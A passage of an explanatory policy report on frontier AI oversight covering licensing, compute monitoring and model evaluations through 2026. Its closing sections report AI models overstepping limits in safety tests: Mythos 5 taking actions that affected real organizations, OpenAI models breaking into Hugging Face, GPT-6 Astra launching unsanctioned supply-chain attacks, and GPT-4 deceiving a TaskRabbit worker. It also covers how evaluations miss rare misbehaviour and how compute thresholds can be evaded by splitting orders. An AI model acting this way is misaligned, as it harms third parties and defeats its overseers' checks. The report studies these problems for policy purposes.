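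The bill requires developers to take part in the programme and supply information, but it sets no pass mark and does not explicitly let the energy secretary block a system that performs badly. This is weaker than the description in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which said the bill banned deployment until a system met its safety criteria. The department would give the developer a report on the tests. Within 360 days of the law taking effect, the secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The senators had moved closer to the sequence in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which put collecting information before licensing.

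Even this milder version stalled. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the day the senators introduced the bill and it went to committee. In June 2026, lawmakers from both parties released a 269-page draft of a "Great American AI Act". It relied on company reports and compulsory outside audits, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring a licence for frontier models.

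### Objections and replies

Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies audits of AI systems, objected that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Established firms can afford lawyers and lengthy tests more easily than newcomers. The objection was harder to dismiss because the best-known advocate of licensing ran OpenAI, one of the leading companies.

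Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a licensing system could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and action against abuses of market dominance. Whittlestone proposed combining licensing with competition rules and legal liability to address this risk. Open Philanthropy, which funded several of the organizations, replied that the costs would fall on the largest firms.

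Open Philanthropy's reply is convincing for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, since it would never need a licence. It is less convincing for a company trying to overtake OpenAI or Google, because such a company would have to train a model large enough to need a licence and pay the full cost of compliance out of a smaller income. Whittlestone's answer addresses this case only if legislators pass the competition rules along with the licence. The senators' 2023 framework included liability, but none of its five headings concerned market power.

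Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a related worry. A licensing agency would need staff who understand frontier models, and much of that expertise is inside the companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making former officials wait before joining companies. These precautions are sensible, but the problem is hard to avoid. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself lists company affiliations for a third of its authors.

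But not all AI companies wanted licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it, although Anderljung and colleagues thank him for commenting on their paper. Anthropic had recommended independent auditors instead. This disagreement counts against the idea that licensing was simply a plan by the leading companies to protect themselves, but it doesn't answer Raji's objection, because a law can entrench companies that never asked for it.

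Anderljung and colleagues called the open release of models an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account. But they also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model if new dangers appeared, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded it. They compared holding back a model to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But a dangerous model, unlike most software flaws, may have no fix, so a licence could amount to an indefinite ban on open release for the most capable models.

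Anderljung and colleagues also feared that regulating too soon could lock in poor requirements, slow safety research, and lead companies to move to countries with looser rules. To prevent such moves, the researchers suggested regulating which models people in a country could use, since companies would still want those customers.

Finally, they warned that a government power to hold back frontier models had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests", and asked what checks and balances could contain it.

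### Government control of releases in 2026

That question became urgent under President Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and promised to keep regulation light. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began preparing an order on testing such models. It cancelled a signing ceremony hours before the start, reportedly after calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, according to an analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access period from 90 days to 30.

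Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, none of this authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and notes that major developers might decline to take part.

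Ten days after the signing, the government used a separate export control directive to restrict access to two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the concern to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

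The legal basis was most likely a 2018 export law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this for sales of chip technology to China, but never this broadly. If this reading is correct, the government did literally require a licence, although it used a law that Congress had written for exports.

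The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then OpenAI had agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners vetted by the government. The company objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a general release.

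The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applied to closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempted American open models. Industry executives said it would be risky to skip the government review.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing". His paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Conner used the same label in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What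 Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, describing an involuntary system of prior approval. The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The events of June and July support Conner's view. One company lost access to its market for more than two weeks, and another delayed a launch until the government agreed to it. After that, companies have little reason to treat a request as voluntary. But these are two cases within a few weeks, and while the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell how the administration has applied it since.

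The table compares the 2026 arrangements with what Anderljung and colleagues and the two senators had proposed.

| | Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New regulation, if evidence of severe risk justifies it | Act of Congress | Executive order and export controls |
| Models covered | General-purpose models that could threaten public safety | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Closed American models with leading hacking abilities |
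| Permission to train | Possibly | No, but duties begin when training does | No |
| Condition for release | Meeting safety standards | Taking part in government tests | Formally none; in practice, government agreement |
| Who decides | Left open | Energy Department tests, without an express power to refuse | NSA selects the models; the administration negotiates releases |
| Open models | Restricted if dangerous | Same duties as closed models | American models exempt |
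| Penalty | Fines or loss of licence | At least $1 million a day | None in the order; export controls in one case |

The 2026 system resembles a licence to release in that officials examine a powerful model first and the company waits for their agreement. It differs mostly in the safeguards on that decision. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards written with help from many groups, whereas the administration's tests are classified and cover only hacking. The treatment of open models is nearly the opposite of what they proposed, since they worried most about models that no one could withdraw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary on the action against Anthropic, called it "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

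The 2023 proposals could have led to a different outcome. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. That position is much closer to *Frontier AI Regulation* than to the directive the company had just received, and it is a move away from Clark's earlier opposition. The classified tests could help to build such a process. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark of this kind to show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

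Conner wants Congress to pass a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a model. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

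## Oversight of computing power

A licensing agency would need to know which companies were about to train a powerful model. Most of the policy organizations wanted governments to find out by monitoring computing power, or "compute", meaning the specialized chips used for training and the data centres that house them. Several proposals called only for this monitoring, without licensing, so that governments would know who was building what.

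### Why compute

Compute is easier to measure than data, algorithms or talent, as the 2022 evidence to the British review had argued. Cloud companies rent out chips in their data centres and bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a cloud company can calculate this total without looking at the customer's code or data. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

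Compute is also scarce. A model like GPT-4 needed thousands of specialized chips running for months, according to the Future of Life Institute, and few organizations could afford that. Few companies supply compute. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, all of them American, so one government could regulate much of the market.

Overseeing compute helps a regulator only if compute substantially affects what a model can do, and in 2023 it appeared to. The Future of Life Institute's April brief reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. In their July response to the White House, Schuett and colleagues wrote that more compute, more data and more parameters predictably made models more capable. They thought governments could use compute to see who was developing AI, to influence who got access to it, and to cut off a developer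 that broke the rules.

Compute is a poor measure of the risk from narrow systems. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some small, specialized models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They left such models to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover much harmless work.

### A worked example

The approximation for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows where a model falls. Take one with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family of 2024:

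6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the former American threshold was 10²⁶. This model is well over the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. GPT-4 is also between the two thresholds, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 70 times GPT-3's 3 × 10²³.

A cloud company would easily notice an order for a run this large, which it would measure in chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run would then need 25 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips working day and night for about 65 days.

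The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the model above used one eighth of its parameters, its training compute would drop to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. It would be less capable than the full version but would cost far less to train.

### Reports of large training runs

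The least demanding proposal would have required developers to tell the government about large training runs. Schuett and colleagues suggested starting with a voluntary pilot for a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies would share their compute use and capability test results before and during training.

A developer's report of a training run gives officials some warning, but it does not stop the run. A company can also hide a run by not reporting it, so a government has a way to check if it also gets reports from the chip supplier.

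### Checks on cloud customers

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to put similar duties on companies that provide compute. Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, had already called for similar rules.

At the time, no American cloud company had to verify who was renting its AI chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet, and the Future of Life Institute noted in April that some were doing so. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it could push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting over exporting, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

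Their scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a threshold, at first roughly the compute that went into GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the rule would affect only a handful of customers.
2. The provider tracks each customer's total use and begins its checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. It identifies the company, its directors and its real owners, compares their details with government registers, and asks in general terms what the compute is for.
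4. It reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. Warning signs might include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, or an order for much more compute than today's leading models need.
5. It keeps records, and refuses service where the law requires it.

The checks would also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity. In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggested that this could stop an AI system from renting compute on its own behalf, for example to run copies of itself.

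Customers might get around such a scheme by splitting their orders. Some bank customers did this with their money because American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. If a developer placed an order the size of the worked example with each of three cloud companies, the orders would total 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, but each company would see only 3.6 × 10²⁵. Dividing one training run this way would be awkward, though a developer might manage it by breaking a project into parts. Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on this.

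Providers also have difficulty confirming what a customer is doing. Like training, running a finished model for millions of users takes a lot of compute, and some cloud services deliberately prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how the customer wants the chips connected and how long the customer wants to use them, because training a model and running it tend to differ in both.

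Customer checks alone would miss some of the most important developers, because companies such as Google own their chips and do not need to rent computing power to train a model. A government would therefore need the reporting duty as well. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for such companies to keep similar records on themselves, but left the question to further research.

Enforcement would matter too. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. By 2022, complying with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion that year. Egan and Heim expected a far smaller burden for compute because few customers would cross the threshold.

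### A risk assessment before access

The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to control access to compute as well as monitor it. Before getting access, developers would have to complete the risk assessment described in the institute's April brief. The assessment would include a detailed plan for reducing risks to individuals and society, and would consider what might go wrong when other companies built on the developer's model.

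In practice this is close to a licence to train, enforced at the data centre. The brief calls for the "completion" of an assessment but does not explain who would judge it or what would count as failing. The measure is mostly paperwork if nobody can fail, but if an official can refuse access, it is a licence and needs standards and an appeals process.

A reviewer assessing a developer before training has no model to test. The reviewer can examine the developer's security, plans and record with earlier models, but some dangerous abilities may appear only later. Schuett and colleagues proposed a more gradual version, which they called "more compute, more responsibility", in which companies would face additional reviews as they sought more compute.

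### Chips that record training

Shavit took on a harder case, in which a developer or a foreign government is actively trying to cheat. The comparison was with nuclear inspections. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, so an inspector has to find out how the owner used them. Shavit's design has four parts:

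- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters, or weights, which works like a fingerprint of the training run.
- The developer keeps a record of each run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model.
- An inspector examines a random sample of chips and matches the snapshots to the developer's records. The two sides then check that the recorded training really would have produced those weights. They can do much of this with hashes, short codes computed from a file that do not reveal its contents.
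- Countries that make the chips track where they go, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If one chip in a hundred was used in a forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one such chip about 95% of the time.

Inspectors could enforce more than a limit on compute. They could check whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, or whether a model scored above an agreed level on a test. Customer checks cannot reveal either, because the cloud company knows only who the customer is and roughly how much compute the customer used.

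The design has limits that better engineering would not remove. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it without leaving a trace on the monitored chips and run it on ordinary gaming hardware. Shavit excluded personal computers because policing them would be unacceptable. Chips without the recording software can also train models, so inspectors can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size.

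### From proposal to rule

The British review that received the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2022 evidence did not take up compute monitoring, perhaps because ministers had set up the review to find out how much computing capacity the country needed. A 2023 response called the omission a missed opportunity. OpenAI was a party to that response, according to a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the company was asking for oversight that would apply to its own training runs.

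The United States acted first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The reports had to cover training plans, protection against theft, and safety test results.

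Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, giving each cluster's location and total computing power. The duty applied to clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. It covered the gap in Egan and Heim's scheme because it applied to companies that owned their chips.

In July, Schuett and colleagues had asked for reports of large training runs, and Anderljung and colleagues had used 10²⁶ operations as their example of a threshold. RAND also helped prepare Biden's order. But the order's similarity to these proposals does not prove that they led to it, and checks on cloud customers were an older idea. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers to deter hackers. Biden's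 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

The Department of Commerce (2024) cited both orders in a draft rule published in January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, cloud companies would have to set up a programme to identify customers, verify the foreign ones, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report certain training runs. ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, is the industry term for renting computers over the internet.) The draft was narrower than what Egan and Heim wanted, because an American company could rent any amount of compute without the same verification.

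On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the duty to report training runs and clusters. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports four months earlier but had not finalized it. The cloud rule had a better chance of surviving because it also rested on Trump's own 2021 order, but it stalled too. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was marked as proposed, not final, in the copy AGORA collected in March 2025.

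The federal system of 2026 has no compute threshold and selects models through classified tests of their hacking ability. California's law on company safety frameworks still uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European threshold is one-tenth of the former American one, and it triggers safety duties as well as reporting.

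### Falling compute requirements

The main objection to all these thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ by late 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

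In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to an Anthropic clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If Biden's order had survived with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models.

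Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. This weakens the case for a fixed threshold but supports making reports compulsory, because outsiders had usually guessed wrong.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would let researchers publish better training methods because it assumes that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if smaller clusters are enough. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

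A third participant, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and Nesov thought the strongest, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more compute. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, in which case a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. How much compute most new models use is a separate question from how much the most dangerous ones need.

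Defenders of thresholds had expected the problem. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the threshold might need to fall as algorithms became more efficient, or could rise if society became better at handling the risks, and that the government should review it regularly with industry. They thought it should also reflect measures of capability other than compute. The threshold would identify the few developers who deserved a closer look, and other methods would then determine how dangerous their models were. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define and update the technical conditions, and set the figure at 10²⁶ until it did. The European Commission can also change its threshold and apply the same duties to a model below it.

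This answers the complaint that any particular number will go out of date, but it deals less well with the long-term trend, because every reduction brings in more developers. At GPT-4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $9 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. The case for monitoring compute depended on only a small number of organizations being able to use it on this scale. Shavit's minimum detectable run also limits how low the threshold can usefully go, since a government gains little from setting it below the level at which it can catch violations.

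Efficiency gains may not help small developers as much as these calculations imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improved methods work best in large training runs. In a hypothetical example, mixtures of experts make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson was writing about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, but the point also applies to small developers, who cannot assume that they will get the full benefit of a method that Anthropic or OpenAI discovered at scale.

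Compute also matters beyond the final training run. Kaplan still called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need chips to try out new methods. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better long-term guide to its capabilities than the size of any one run. Biden's order required companies to report both large training runs and large computing clusters, but the cluster requirement attracted much less attention than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs.

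AI companies have begun to discuss other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it is measured before the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at both while its loss stayed the same. Kaplan welcomed the discussion and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that basing a limit on loss had drawbacks.

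*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

Both ideas relate more directly to what worries people about advanced AI than a count of operations does, but they are harder to check from outside. A cloud company can add up a customer's chip-hours but cannot see the model's loss or tell who designed the next model, so a regulator would have to trust the developer's account or send an inspector.

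## Model evaluations, outside audits and government access to models

A government can use compute records to identify who is training a large model, but it needs other ways to find out what the model can do. In 2023 the policy organizations wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, independent auditors to check the results, and a government body to examine the models directly.

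The method came from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which appeared days before the extinction statement. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind. The rest included Yoshua Bengio, two people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

### Capabilities and tendencies

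Shevlane and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would do so. They considered harm extreme if it involved, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities to test for. Some, such as hacking and obtaining weapons, would mainly help human criminals. Others would help a model escape its operators' control, such as recognizing when it is being tested, or "self-proliferation", which means copying itself to other computers and earning the money to run them. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

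Shevlane and colleagues called tests of tendencies "alignment evaluations". These tests might check whether a model resists being shut down, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or colludes with other AI systems. The researchers expected them to be harder to build. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could really prevent the shutdown. They suggested giving models staged opportunities to misbehave in many settings, and studying their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

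As a rule of thumb, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or its goals were harmful. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave well.

### When to test, and who should do it

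Before training a new model, the developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs and try to predict how the new one would turn out. It would then test the new model at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the developer would delay or pause training, change its methods, or settle for a weaker model. Company policies that commit a developer to stopping if tests give certain results grew out of the same idea.

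The results would inform a risk assessment before release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum period for this testing, including outsiders' time with the model. Tests would continue after release. Even a model meant only for the company's own engineers might need testing before they start using it, since a coding assistant could insert hidden flaws into the company's software.

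The developer's staff would run many of the tests because they know the model best and have the most access to it. Outside researchers would also get access, and an independent auditor would judge whether the model was safe enough to release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that governments make outside audits compulsory for highly capable general-purpose models. Thirteen of the people who made that suggestion worked for companies that would face the audits.

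### A British pilot for sharing information

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to give the British government early access to their models. That week the Centre for the Governance of AI published a more detailed plan, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Nikhil Mulani and Whittlestone. They pointed out that nobody had yet worked out how the pledge would work in practice, and doubted that access alone would give officials enough warning.

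They had interviewed policy researchers, officials and AI company staff, and they proposed a voluntary pilot:

1. It would cover only new models that used an especially large amount of compute or had especially general abilities.
2. Ideally at least a month before training, the company would send the government a "training run report". The compute section would give the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, and where the chips were and who provided them.
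3. During training, the company would send fuller versions. These would include the results of its tests for harmful tendencies and dangerous capabilities, and explain who ran the tests and with what precautions.
4. Ideally at least a month before release, it would send another version and could let officials try the model. A final report would follow after release.
5. A policy manager and two technical specialists in the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit, would study the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and national security planners.

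Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the government could not replace the reports by using a model itself, because a company could run tests that the government did not yet have the skill to run, some facts could not be learned by using a model, and a report could arrive before the model was finished. The government's own policy paper in March had already mentioned possible compulsory reports for models above a certain size.

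Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. Secrets might leak to competitors or criminals, so only a few trusted officials would see complete reports. Companies that have to report bad results also have a reason to look for fewer of them, so Mulani and Whittlestone suggested promising companies that the government would use the information only in certain ways, and perhaps protecting them from liability. Such protection could conflict with the demands of the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which wanted developers to be liable for harm.

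### The August briefing

Mulani and Whittlestone made the pilot part of a wider plan in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a briefing for British policymakers that they wrote with Janjeva and other colleagues. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, published it while the government was preparing for its global summit.

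Janjeva and colleagues divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; deployment and use; and longer-term spread through society. They wanted the government to act at the stage where a risk first arises. For example, developers can deal with some kinds of bias during training. Job losses, however, build up as many organizations adopt AI, and no test of a single model would reveal them.

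The main recommendations had three goals:

- **Better information.** Developers should report more to regulators. The government should collect and analyze incidents in which AI causes harm, and track trends such as job losses and public attitudes.
- **Better practice.** The government should promote training methods that protect privacy, work with industry and civil society on impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, and coordinate the watermarking of AI-generated content.
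- **Incentives and enforcement.** The government should invest in ways for developers to prove that their systems are trustworthy. It should ban autonomous AI agents from certain roles in critical infrastructure, such as control of the power supply, and explore licensing, registration and liability.

The briefing went further on audits than most of the 2023 lists. Auditors would examine the model, the company's management and how customers used the product, and the government might need to accredit them. For frontier models, Janjeva and colleagues thought audits based on tests for high-risk capabilities would be particularly useful. They expected a licensing system to take many years and suggested a register of companies training the most sophisticated language models as a first step.

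They also wanted the government to consult people AI had already harmed, and warned that otherwise the loudest voices, often from industry, could set the agenda.

### What governments obtained

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased models from theft, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. These promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the agreement did not provide for an inspector or fines.

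Janjeva and colleagues wrote that AI companies had far more money and expertise than governments, and that this was arguably why governments "find it easier to welcome voluntary commitments" than to regulate.

In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain turned a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up earlier that year into a testing body, the AI Safety Institute. The institute was much larger than the three-person team in the pilot, and it ran its own tests instead of mainly reading the companies' reports. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before and after release. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American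 one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

The British institute, known as UK AISI, has had a good deal of access in practice. It reports studying more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Companies have also let it test models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. These tests show what a model can do if someone gets around its safeguards.

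But a company can still decline to submit a model for testing. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company had limited the model to American organizations and was working with the US government on wider access. The export restrictions of June had already shown that the US government could cut off foreigners' access to a model. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, so its access varied by company.

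In July 2026 some outside testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Neither Britain nor the United States has adopted the compulsory minimum testing period that Shevlane and colleagues suggested.

### What a test can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't certify that the model is safe, because a better prompt, more tools or more attempts might have changed the result. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted testers to try hard to draw out hidden abilities, including by giving a model extra training. They still called evaluation "necessary" but "not sufficient", and feared that good test results would give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models.

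Reassuring results from capability tests can quickly go out of date. In April 2026 a model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

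The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the public versions, but it does show that the models could find attack routes nobody had planned for them. Both models succeeded every time, so Zero Energy can no longer show which is better at hacking.

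Tests of tendencies have a different problem because bad behaviour may be rare. In a test it described in August 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access and the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

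That is a rate of about 21%. If the institute had run the test only five times, and each run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, the probability of seeing nothing amiss would have been

(34/43)⁵ ≈ 0.31

or almost one in three. If the model misbehaved in only one run in 500, even 43 runs would have a 92% chance of missing it. Millions of people use the leading models, so behaviour that rare could still occur thousands of times.

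### Tests that caused harm

Shevlane and colleagues had warned that testing could itself be dangerous. They gave a mild example from a test by ARC Evals, in which GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. In the extreme case, they added, a badly managed test of whether a model could spread itself might end with the model doing so.

By 2026, models could do real damage. The Mythos 5 incident involved an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidering their design, according to its *Building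 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Testers can avoid such harm by simulating everything a model interacts with. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used other AI models to simulate the outside world, so Astra's actions reached no real computer. Testers asked Astra only to complete a hacking exercise, but it carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A drawback of simulation is that it gives a model more reason to suspect that its surroundings aren't real.

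### Models that suspect a test

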